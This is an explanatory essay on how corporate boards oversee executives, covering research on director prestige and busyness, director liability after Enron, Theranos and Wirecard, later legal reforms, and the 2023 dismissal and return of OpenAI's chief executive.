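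Chen, Hambrick and Pollock (2008), in *Puttin' on the ritz*, followed 242 software companies through the year before they first sold shares to the public. They found that companies that already had prestigious executives and directors attracted more of them, as the signalling argument would predict. But companies without such people also recruited them aggressively as the sale approached, and paid more to get them.

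*How much prestige is enough?* (Pollock, Chen and colleagues, 2010), a study of 257 software companies selling shares for the first time, found that the benefit to a company's valuation grew with each additional prestigious director or executive. Companies therefore have a reason to recruit famous people, but investors can't tell from this finding whether those people will look at the accounts.

*Research examines impact of prestige on corporate board dynamics* (2013), a Pennsylvania State University release, describes a study by Abhijith Acharya and Tim Pollock of companies that had recently gone public. Chief executives were more likely to recruit prestigious directors if they had founded the company or had few outsiders on the board, and less likely if they owned a larger share of the company.

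Theranos fits the first part of this finding but not the last, since Holmes was a founder and owned about half the shares. The finding also shows why a correlation between famous directors and failure would be hard to interpret. If founder-run companies were more prone to fraud, and founders also preferred famous directors, then fraud would be more common at companies with famous directors even if those directors did no harm.

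Directors also choose which companies to serve. *Why do directors join poorly performing firms* notes that a troubled company brings its directors extra work, damage to their reputation and sometimes a greater risk of lawsuits, so many have reason to leave when they see trouble coming. The directors who remain may then be the least alert or the most loyal. In that case, the board's makeup is partly a result of the company's troubles, and it would be a mistake to treat it as their cause.

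### The best evidence for prestige

Khedar and colleagues make the strongest recent case for famous directors. They measure prestige by British honours, such as knighthoods, because people win them through a demanding selection process and display them next to their names. They compare 375 appointments of honoured directors to companies on the London stock market between 2003 and 2020 with 2,948 appointments of other independent directors.

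In the three days around an announcement, the company's shares rose on average by 0.5 per cent more than market movements would explain, or £5 million for a company worth £1 billion. The rise was about 1 per cent for the first honoured director on a board and almost zero for later ones, whereas in the American software companies each new name added value. Perhaps an established British company needs only one such name to reassure investors, while a new company needs as many as it can get.

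The companies' return on assets (profit as a percentage of the value of everything they own) also improved afterwards, by 1.8 to 2.5 per cent compared with companies that appointed directors without honours. The average return in the sample was about 6 per cent, so if the improvement is in percentage points, as it appears to be, a single part-time director would account for a gain of about a third, which is hard to believe. Khedar and colleagues matched the companies on size, past profits and many other characteristics, but a sought-after director may still choose a company whose prospects are improving in ways the data do not show.

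Share prices rose most at companies where investors had most reason to be nervous. Appointing a first honoured director raised the share price by 1.67 per cent at companies with volatile shares but by only 0.36 per cent at steadier ones. Small companies and those with low profits also gained more. Khedar and colleagues think investors expect such directors to monitor management and bring useful contacts. Or a famous name may reassure people most when they know least about a company, and a fraudulent company would want the same reassurance.

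Share prices reflect what investors expect of a director rather than the director's later conduct. Khedar and colleagues did not measure fraud themselves, but they cite earlier research in which reputable directors were more likely to dissent and regulators punished them less often. This supports the idea that directors with a good reputation are careful to protect it. However, the paper also cites a finding that chief executives who win awards are more likely to commit financial misconduct.

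### Directors with too many boards

Well-known directors are often invited to join boards, and each board they join leaves less time for the others. In December 2000, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Elaine Chao would join George W. Bush's cabinet and would therefore leave the boards of six listed companies. All six share prices rose, by an average of 3.8 per cent more than expected over two days. Fich and Shivdasani (2006) start *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* with this story but warn against drawing strong conclusions from it, since investors may have been pleased to have a connection to the cabinet.

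Their main study covers 508 large American industrial companies between 1989 and 1995. They call outside directors busy if they sit on at least three boards, and a board busy if at least half its outside directors are. About one board in five was busy. They mostly compared each company with itself over time, to help separate the effect of its board from that of its other characteristics.

Companies with busy boards were worth less, by about $40 million for a company with $1 billion of assets. This is a difference of about 0.04 in the ratio of a company's market value to its value in the accounts. Their return on assets was lower by about a quarter of a percentage point, which Fich and Shivdasani acknowledge is not a large effect.

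They found a bigger difference in how boards responded to poor performance. If a company's return on assets fell by 50 per cent relative to its industry, the chance that the chief executive would lose the job rose by 6.9 percentage points when the board was independent and not busy, but by only 1.5 points when it was independent and busy. The smaller rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Busy independent directors seem to have been little better than insiders at responding to poor performance.

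But the estimate is fragile. Boards forced out only 58 chief executives in the sample, and if busy boards made a proportionate share of these dismissals, the comparison depends on about a dozen cases. The result also depends on the definition of a busy board. Fich and Shivdasani found no significant effect when they used the average number of seats per director, as an earlier study had done. They defend their own measure on the grounds that one director with many seats can distort an average. The three outside directors of the casino company MGM Grand, for example, averaged nearly four seats each, but only because one of them sat on eight boards.

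They also looked for signs that the cause ran the other way, with struggling companies appointing busy directors, and found none. Busy directors tended to come from companies that were doing well, and were more likely to leave after poor results. That pattern should have made busy boards look better than they were, so this study is stronger evidence of a causal link than most in the field.

Fame and busyness often go together, but not always. Politicians were more likely than others to be busy when they joined a new board. But in 1993 former First Lady Rosalynn Carter sat on only one listed company's board, that of the newspaper company Gannett, while a less famous Gannett director who had worked at the Federal Reserve sat on nine. A company concerned about directors' time can count their board seats, regardless of how famous they are.

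### Expertise is harder to count

There is less evidence on expertise, mainly because it is hard to measure. Fich and Shivdasani recorded whether a company had a director from its own industry. Companies that did were worth slightly more and earned slightly higher returns, but both differences could have been due to chance. Ueng and colleagues also found no significant benefit from any characteristic other than independence.

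Khedar and colleagues found that investors reacted best to directors honoured for specialised work, with share prices rising by an average of 0.8 per cent when they were appointed. Investors barely reacted to directors honoured for services to business. Long-term performance also improved more when the new director suited the company's particular needs.

That last result seems the most useful. Expertise probably helps when it matches the claim that directors need to test, and counting experts doesn't show whether it matches. A researcher might well record Theranos's board as having medical expertise, although it lacked the kind needed to check a blood analyser. Kleingarn's background in lending was the kind needed to assess the loan guarantees at Wirecard, but a list of directors' qualifications would show both boards simply as having expertise.

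### How much the make-up of a board explains

The studies agree most closely about the dismissal of chief executives. Hwang and Kim found that boards react more strongly to poor results when their independent directors also have no social ties to the chief executive. Fich and Shivdasani, using a different sample and different measures, found a stronger reaction when independent directors don't hold too many other board seats. Both findings fit the argument that a director needs several qualities at once, and they are a good reason to choose directors who are independent and have enough time for the job.

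Dismissing a chief executive for poor results is easier than catching a fraud, because everybody can see poor results. Enron and Wirecard reported excellent results, so boards that judged Kenneth Lay and Markus Braun by the published figures would have kept them in their jobs. To catch a fraud, directors have to doubt good news, and nobody has shown that independence on paper or a light workload reliably makes them do so.

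The evidence supports having a reasonable number of outside directors to guard against fraud, but gives little reason to expect much from adding more. The studies also show that companies seek prestigious directors and that investors pay for that prestige. They do not show that famous directors make fraud more likely, and neither can the three collapses. An investor would be wise not to treat a famous board as evidence either way about the accounts.

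Part of the trouble is that researchers study what companies publish. Annual filings list directors' ages, jobs and other board seats, but not which director asked for the bank's letter or whether anyone asked again when it failed to arrive. In *Signaling Firm Value through Board Structure*, Certo, Daily and Dalton (2001) observed that nobody had yet established a systematic relationship between boards and company performance. Nine years later, Beasley and colleagues found weak results of their own and called for more research on how boards work and how different checks interact.

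## What did courts and lawmakers change afterwards?

Courts, unlike researchers, can make directors explain under oath what they asked and what answers they got, but they have been much less successful at making directors pay. Much of what the public knows about Theranos's board comes from depositions in investors' lawsuits. One of these suits ended in July 2018 with a confidential settlement that kept the depositions open to the public, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm that brought it.

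### Who paid

In October 2004, 18 former Enron directors agreed to settle the main shareholder lawsuit for $168 million. Insurers paid $155 million, and ten of the directors paid the other $13 million themselves (Insurance Journal, 2005). The University of California, which led the suit, said the $13 million came from insider trading and that the directors had to give it up (UCSF's *UC Reaches $168-Million Settlement with Enron Directors in Securities Fraud Case*, 2005), but because the directors settled, no court ruled on this claim. According to a lawyer's blog post, *Enron outside directors settlement*, each of the ten paid about a tenth of what they had gained by selling Enron shares in the period the suit covered. If so, they kept nearly $120 million between them.

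The outside directors paid another $1.5 million to settle a Department of Labor case about employees' pensions. Most of it went to the employees, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fox News.

Bebchuk (2005) argued in *What's $13 Million Among Friends?* that Enron's directors had still not been held accountable in any meaningful way. The $13 million in the title is about 0.02 per cent of the some $60 billion that shareholders had lost.

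Yet even this was highly unusual. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, searched 25 years of American cases for outside directors of public companies who had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. They found 13 cases, only one of which followed a trial.

Directors rarely pay shareholders out of their own pockets, mostly because of insurance. A company normally covers its directors' legal costs and settlements, and it buys a policy that pays if it can't. A trial would use up the insurance money that the shareholders hope to collect and expose the directors to a larger bill, so both sides prefer to settle for a sum the policy covers. According to Black and colleagues, well-insured directors face a serious risk only in a "perfect storm". The company must be insolvent, the likely damages must exceed the policy's limit, the shareholders must have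 an unusually strong claim under securities law or a large one over a share offering, and the people at fault must be rich enough to be worth pursuing. Enron came close to this, as did the telecoms company WorldCom, whose 12 outside directors paid $24.75 million.

The count of 13 is probably too low, because settlements are often confidential. A shorter article on the same research, *Outside Directors' Liability* (2005), had found only one personal payment in a settlement before Enron and WorldCom, so further searching apparently found more. But the known payments are still few among several thousand lawsuits. Directors guessed that they paid in about 5 per cent of the lawsuits.

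That exaggerated fear complicates the argument for making directors pay more. The law may already deter them more than the payments suggest, and higher payments might mainly persuade good candidates to decline. *Outside Director Liability: A Policy Analysis* (2006), a companion paper by Black and colleagues, argues that a system with almost no personal liability may be justifiable. Directors also stand to lose their reputations and the value of their own shares. But Enron directors who had sold their shares at high prices had much less to lose from the collapse.

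At Theranos, no outside director is known to have paid anything. In its first complaint, Partner Fund Management accused Holmes and Balwani of lying (Fortune, 2016). Theranos settled both of the fund's suits in May 2017 without disclosing the terms (California Healthline, *Troubled Theranos Settles Lawsuit With Hedge Fund*). The fund had argued that Theranos misled its own directors as well, which strengthened the case against Holmes but would have made it awkward to blame the board.

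### Wirecard's deputy chairman in court

Michael Jaffé, Wirecard's insolvency administrator, sued four former executives and two former members of the supervisory board. The case concerned Ocap, a company whose managing director had worked for Wirecard. Wirecard lent Ocap €100 million without security in March 2020, while KPMG was still investigating, and bought €100 million of Ocap's bonds without checking what they were worth.

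In September 2024, a Munich court ordered Braun and two other executives to pay €140 million. They are jointly liable with Marsalek, against whom the court had already ruled in his absence. Baker McKenzie (2025) doubts that the executives have the money, and their insurance will not cover intentional crimes.

The same judgment, LG München I's *Vorstandshaftung für unbesicherte Darlehnsvergabe ("Wirecard")* (2024), found that Stefan Klestil, the supervisory board's deputy chairman, had breached his duty but did not have to pay damages. He had asked the right questions early on. In December 2017, he emailed Marsalek to ask why Wirecard's bank was carrying the whole risk of default when another company, with little experience, did the lending, and why the bank had no information about the owner's finances. Marsalek typed his answers into the email, and four days later the bank extended an existing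 loan to Ocap.

In November 2018, Braun and Marsalek had another €100 million paid out to Ocap without the supervisory board's consent, although Wirecard's rules required it for loans above €10 million. The board approved the loan in December, and in June 2019 it raised the threshold for its consent to €80 million.

The court held that the board should have tightened its control once KPMG began its investigation, because it already knew that management had ignored the rules. The court left open whether Klestil could excuse himself by pointing to the lawyers who had attended every meeting. The claim against him failed on causation because Jaffé did not prove that a stricter rule would have prevented the loss. The court was not convinced that executives who had ignored the old rule would have obeyed a new one.

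So the executives' disobedience created Klestil's duty to act but also spared him liability for failing to act. The logic is sound in itself, but it means a supervisory board may face less liability the more openly management defies it.

German law allows a supervisory board to remove an executive for a gross breach of duty, and paying out €100 million without the board's consent was at least a strong candidate for one. Sharecast's *Court orders former Wirecard executives to pay €140m* reports that Klestil's spokesperson took the ruling to show that supervisory boards are "ultimately powerless" when executives bypass them, which goes too far. The judgment did not decide the claim against Wulf Matthias, the former chairman. Its published version lists an appeal to Munich's higher regional court, but no decision on it.

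### The duty of oversight

American shareholders who want to hold directors liable for failing to look for wrongdoing usually rely on the duty of oversight. It dates from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Delaware's courts had previously said that directors need not look for wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. In *Caremark*, the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. He also warned that a claim that directors had breached this duty was possibly the hardest in company law for a plaintiff to win.

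Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. A plaintiff has to prove one of two things:

- the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls; or
- they set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

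In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The law treats that knowing failure as bad faith and a breach of the duty of loyalty, so the company's charter cannot exempt them from damages as it can for carelessness. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reporting system, even though it had failed.

Almost every such claim failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The board's minutes contained little evidence that directors had been told of the results. The directors argued that the company had followed food regulations and that management regularly briefed them on "operations". The Delaware Supreme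 Court allowed the case to proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream and that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

Courts look harder at central risks because a failure to monitor them is much stronger evidence that directors were not honestly trying to do their job. No board can follow everything, so having no system for a minor risk may simply reflect sensible priorities. That explanation is much harder to believe when directors had no way of hearing about the one thing that could kill customers and ruin the company. Later plaintiffs used the same argument about a drug trial at Clovis Oncology and about aircraft safety at Boeing, whose directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

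This duty would probably have been a greater threat to Theranos's directors than to Enron's. Blue Bell was also a private company, and accurate results were as central to Theranos as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. Mattis testified that Holmes was his only source of information about the devices. The directors could have answered that her reports at board meetings counted as a monitoring system and that they sincerely believed her, which is a good defence against a charge of bad faith. The shareholders would also have needed to show that at least half the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue, but only George Shultz is known to have heard Tyler's warning.

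Enron was registered in Oregon, but even under Delaware law its directors could have pointed to their annual reviews of the LJM deals. Under *Stone*, directors are liable if they have no oversight system or knowingly ignore the one they have, and even a 15-minute review counts as a system. Plaintiffs would have had to argue that Andersen's warnings were red flags and that the directors had consciously ignored them.

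### Delaware's presumption of independence

In March 2025, Delaware changed its law in favour of directors. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's test of independence, courts must now presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. A plaintiff can rebut that presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The shareholders in the 2003 Oracle case, who relied on social and academic ties, would find their case harder to make today.

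Supporters said companies were leaving for Texas and Nevada because they could not predict which friendships a Delaware judge would count. But the change gives legal weight to the same kind of checklist that missed the social ties Hwang and Kim measured. In early 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*.

The presumption applies to conflicted deals and does not change the duty of oversight. However, the same law limits the documents shareholders can inspect before they sue, mostly to formal papers such as minutes and board presentations. The court in *Marchand* relied heavily on what the minutes omitted, so a similar case could probably still succeed. It will be harder to prove that directors ignored a warning they received by email or, like Shultz, at home.

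### What Sarbanes-Oxley would have changed at Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, days after WorldCom went bankrupt, and the stock exchanges tightened their own rules the following year. Several of the new rules address things that happened at Enron.

| New rule | What happened at Enron | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Executives must assess financial controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor tests them** | The board relied on Skilling to approve every LJM deal, which he said was not his job | Large, if the auditor had tested this control properly |
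| **The company must quickly announce any waiver of its ethics code for the finance chief** | The board exempted Fastow in a telephone meeting | Moderate: Enron's filings mentioned his funds, but a separate announcement is harder to miss |
| **The auditor may not sell its client most kinds of consulting** | About half of Andersen's $52 million in 2000 was for work other than the audit | Moderate: Andersen would still have wanted to keep the audit fee |
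| **Outside directors must meet regularly without management** | They did not do so routinely | Small, unless somebody had raised a doubt |
| **The audit committee must have a way for staff to report accounting concerns anonymously** | Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warned Lay about Enron's accounting in August 2001 | Small by then, but perhaps larger if others had used it earlier |
| **The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts** | Fastow was the finance chief | Small: he was already deceiving the board |
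| **Most directors, and the whole audit committee, must be independent** | Most directors were already outsiders | Small, though Urquhart would not have counted as independent |

The most useful rules in this table require somebody to check a specific thing or tell outsiders about it. Rules about who sits on the board would have changed much less. For example, companies must disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert, but Enron could have said it had one, since Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the committee, had taught accounting at Stanford.

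These changes would not have rescued Enron's bad investments. But if its auditor had reported in early 2000 that nobody was properly reviewing the LJM deals, the directors would have found it hard to approve the third fund that October.

### What Germany changed after Wirecard

Germany's Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act took effect in July 2021. It requires listed companies, banks and insurers to have an audit committee. Their supervisory boards must have at least one member with expertise in accounting and another in auditing. When the auditor attends a meeting as an expert, management must now stay out unless the board or committee considers its presence necessary.

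An audit committee would have spared Kleingarn a year of argument and given her a regular place to question EY. The new law would not have helped before 2016, when the board had only three members, because it counts a board of three as its own audit committee. Nor can a law that requires a committee make its members ask questions. Wirecard set one up in 2019, but it had still not met when Eichelmann took over.

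The more important change lets any member of the audit committee, through its chairman, get information directly from the heads of departments such as accounting, internal audit and risk management. The committee must tell the management board immediately when this happens.

Bergdolt (2021), speaking for a German shareholders' association, objected to the draft of this last condition, arguing that if management is notified of every question, asking looks like an accusation and directors will ask only in emergencies. She wanted the heads of these departments to report to the committee regularly. Langenbucher and colleagues had gone further and proposed that the head of internal control report to the supervisory board instead of the management board. Either arrangement would have worked better at Wirecard, because a director who had to justify every conversation would probably have had few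 of them.

Even so, Kleingarn could have used the right in April 2017 to ask Stephan von Erffa, the head of accounting, how anyone had verified the money in Asia. Von Erffa is now on trial, so his answer might not have settled the matter, but a vague answer would have given her a reason to ask the bank.

The law also requires companies to change their auditor after ten years at most, raises the sums for which auditors are liable and gives BaFin direct power to investigate accounts. Bergdolt pointed out that EY had failed for more than three years to request account information from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. A new auditor might have requested it immediately. But EY had audited Wirecard for only about a decade when the company collapsed, so the ten-year limit would have forced a change too late to prevent most of the damage. Companies also still pay their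 auditors directly under the reform. Bergdolt would instead have them pay into a common pool that covers the auditors' fees.

### What private companies escape

Hardly any of these board rules would have applied to Theranos. Sarbanes-Oxley's requirements for audit committees and internal controls cover companies with publicly traded securities, and the exchanges' rules cover only the companies listed on them. The German rules would not have covered a private laboratory company either.

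A company can grow very large while staying outside this system. American law generally requires it to start publishing accounts once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who do not meet a test of wealth or income. In 2012, Congress raised the main limit from 500 to 2,000 and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. Theranos raised more than $700 million from a small number of rich investors without publishing its accounts.

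The usual defence of this exemption is that rich investors can protect themselves by demanding accounts, board seats or an inspection before they invest. But some of Theranos's investors asked for very little, and its patients had no such bargaining power.

Applying Sarbanes-Oxley to Theranos would have helped its board check the company's finances but would have done little to help it check the blood tests. An independent audit committee could hardly have missed the gap between the company's tiny revenue and its forecasts, but the Act doesn't require a board to find out whether a product works. At Theranos, that job fell to laboratory and medical-device regulators, and laboratory inspectors eventually stopped Holmes from running a laboratory. The duty of oversight does cover private companies and risks outside the accounts, so it is the most relevant of these rules to the safety of an AI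 model. But it is enforced through lawsuits, usually after the harm has occurred.

### Compliance on paper

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case against Sarbanes-Oxley in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She reviewed the studies available when Congress acted and found that most did not support the law's main rules on boards and auditors. Fully independent audit committees, for instance, had no clear advantage over mostly independent ones. In her view, Congress panicked and adopted proposals that were already in circulation.

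The Wells Fargo scandal later gave her view some support. So did the work of Beasley and colleagues, who found few differences between the boards of fraudulent and honest companies. If almost every company meets a standard, it does little to help distinguish the honest ones from the fraudulent ones.

*SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a review of more than 120 studies by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, was more favourable. They concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved and that compliance costs had fallen over time. They also warned that the Act's effects are hard to isolate, because it applied to nearly all listed companies at once, leaving few comparable companies to serve as a control group. Their findings are a reasonable answer to the charge that the Act achieved nothing, but most of the improvement they describe is in audits and controls. The review doesn't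 show that independent directors became more willing to challenge a chief executive.

A rule can help a director who wants to use it, even if many boards obey it only on paper. Under today's law, Kleingarn would not have had to bargain with Braun for an audit committee, and she could have kept her objection to the new finance chief.

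## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

The directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acted to check management, as the boards of Enron, Theranos and Wirecard had failed to do. On 17 November 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted what he told them. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

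Most of the detail became public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. After deliberating for two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). No court has therefore decided whether Altman misled the board. The witnesses testified under oath, but the former directors among them were also defending their decision to dismiss him.

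### A board that answered to nobody

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, it restructured to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board stayed in control. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article in *The Economist*, the directors had to represent the interests of humanity rather than those of investors. A majority of them could add or remove directors, and they answered only to themselves. Elizabeth Holmes could have outvoted the rest of Theranos's board with her shares, but nobody could do that at OpenAI.

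The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president, who also chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) were co-founders. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer website Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (who worked at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security). According to OpenAI (2023), the outside directors held no shares in the company. Microsoft, the biggest investor, had put in $13 billion but had no board seat.

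Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one when several directors left in quick succession for various reasons. He and the three outside directors then had four of the six votes.

### How the directors came to distrust Altman

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board first. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, and that she wasn't surprised because she was used to the board knowing little. Robertson, Lopatto and Field also report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern". Musk's lawyers represented Zilis, but Toner's account agrees with hers on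 the main point.

The directors learned about another problem after guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo how OpenAI's Startup Fund, which invested in young companies, was organised. He emailed his colleagues to find out and learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Until then, Altman had counted as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes Toner's account of this and of several attempts by Altman to influence who sat on the board.

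In April 2023, for example, Altman told the directors that D'Angelo should leave because Quora had an app that used other companies' AI models. The board had already agreed that directors would have to leave only if they were closely involved with a company training competing models, and Quora was not training any. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first, and later learned that Altman had never tried to solve the supposed problem. She thought he and Brockman wanted an excuse to get rid of a director who had become more active. Altman also proposed a campaign donation of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea when all three outside directors objected.

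Meanwhile, the board was trying to recruit an AI safety expert and considered four researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead and contributed significantly to the deadlock.

In her own deposition, McCauley confirmed that six complaints about Altman had contributed to the dismissal. Several involve a joint panel with Microsoft that reviewed new models for safety. According to McCauley, Altman

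- dragged his feet over adding a safety expert to the board;
- claimed that the panel had approved three enhancements to the model GPT-4;
- did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the panel's review;
- did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT;
- falsely quoted McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board; and
- falsely claimed that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the panel's review.

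The simplest way to test such claims was to ask the person Altman had quoted. McCauley could judge his account of what she had said about Toner because she knew what she had said. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that she checked the claim about GPT-4 Turbo with Jason Kwon, the senior lawyer concerned, and that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. Her check took one conversation, and directors at Enron, Theranos and Wirecard never made checks of this kind.

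Murati also passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), the two had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". At the outside directors' request, Sutskever put the evidence into a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those three directors, as a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

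### From dismissal to return

The four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November and announced it the next day. They wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he quit.

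At a meeting after the dismissal, senior executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. Over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea but that the other directors were more open to it. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

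By Sunday, the directors had agreed in principle to resign but had not done so, according to Fortune (2023). Murati was now trying to bring Altman back. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field) describes the 78 text messages that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours. In one, she hoped that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". Overnight, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive since Friday morning.

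On Monday, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to the rest of the staff. More than 750 of roughly 800 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them and calling on the board to resign. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he had changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed".

The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director. D'Angelo kept his board seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

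### Why the votes were not enough

The three outside directors kept their legal power throughout. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the outside directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. They gave in because almost all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave.

A threat like this is usually hard to organise, because an employee who resigns alone gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares, and the company carries on. But Microsoft had promised everyone a job, and OpenAI's chief operating officer was discussing with Altman and Nadella what it would cost to pay employees for their shares. He estimated $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The lower figure is about $30 million for each of the 800 employees, though some of the shares may have belonged to people who had already left. The letter then showed each employee that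 almost everyone else was ready to resign.

Many employees probably believed in Altman, but they also stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI collapsed. The outside directors owned no shares, which made them independent of investors but also made it harder to convince employees that the board would protect what they had built.

WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, found that the directors had not expected it to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way". The directors had therefore prepared very little to persuade them. Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation beyond the public statement. If the directors had published two or three of McCauley's examples, employees would have had something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. But some of the examples came from Murati,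 and publishing those could have exposed her as a source.

The directors needed Murati's support more than anyone else's. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve as interim chief executive. But Murati's own complaints had helped persuade the directors, and her endorsement could have done a lot to legitimise it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that the board hadn't followed a trustworthy process or been transparent about its reasons. Both may be right, but the directors chose her for the job and should have secured her public support first.

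OpenAI's directors had a good reason for secrecy. When Theranos's directors told Holmes in 2008 that they meant to replace her, she talked them out of it in two hours. Altman had already tried to remove D'Angelo, and one changed vote would have split OpenAI's board three to three. But secrecy prevented the directors from sounding out senior staff or preparing Microsoft for the news. A board in this position can still write a detailed statement in advance and publish it as soon as the dismissal is public.

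The directors could also have refused to resign and let the staff leave. A nonprofit's directors may have to put its mission before its survival, so Toner's reported remark about destroying the company is less strange than it sounds. But the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, which already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology, with no nonprofit board above them. If the directors wanted somebody to keep overseeing Altman, agreeing on their replacements was probably the better choice.

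### Did they act on thin evidence?

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Sutskever's own testimony. He said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced in such matters. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about several people he had named in the memo, including Kwon, he admitted that he had not spoken to them. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." George Shultz gave the same explanation for never probing Theranos's technology. Sutskever had believed what Murati told him. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel, although the memo dealt with that episode. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

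The outside directors also had personal reasons to want Altman gone. He had tried to push out D'Angelo in April. In October, Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to inappropriate for a director and at one point supported removing her. The dismissal could therefore be seen as a fight over board seats, but if Toner's and McCauley's accounts are accurate, Altman started it by trying to remove directors who were overseeing him.

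The directors also had evidence beyond the memo. They had taken part in the deadlocked search for a safety expert, they knew that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, and McCauley knew what she had said about Toner, so they didn't need to interview anyone about these things. A board may also dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving misconduct to the standard a court would require. The directors probably had enough evidence to justify losing confidence in Altman, but not enough to win over hundreds of employees who hadn't seen any of it.

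The directors could have suspended Altman while an outside firm investigated, as KPMG did at Wirecard. The firm would have tested Murati's claims in a few weeks of interviews and given Altman a chance to reply. Employees might have revolted against a suspension too, but the directors could have asked them to wait for the findings.

### The review and the replies

After Altman returned, the new board commissioned an investigation. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct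 "did not mandate removal". The new board then declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

Even if both main findings are correct, the directors could have been mistaken about the facts when they accurately described why they acted, and they could have had good reason to dismiss Altman without being required to. The summary does not establish whether Altman made the false statements that McCauley described.

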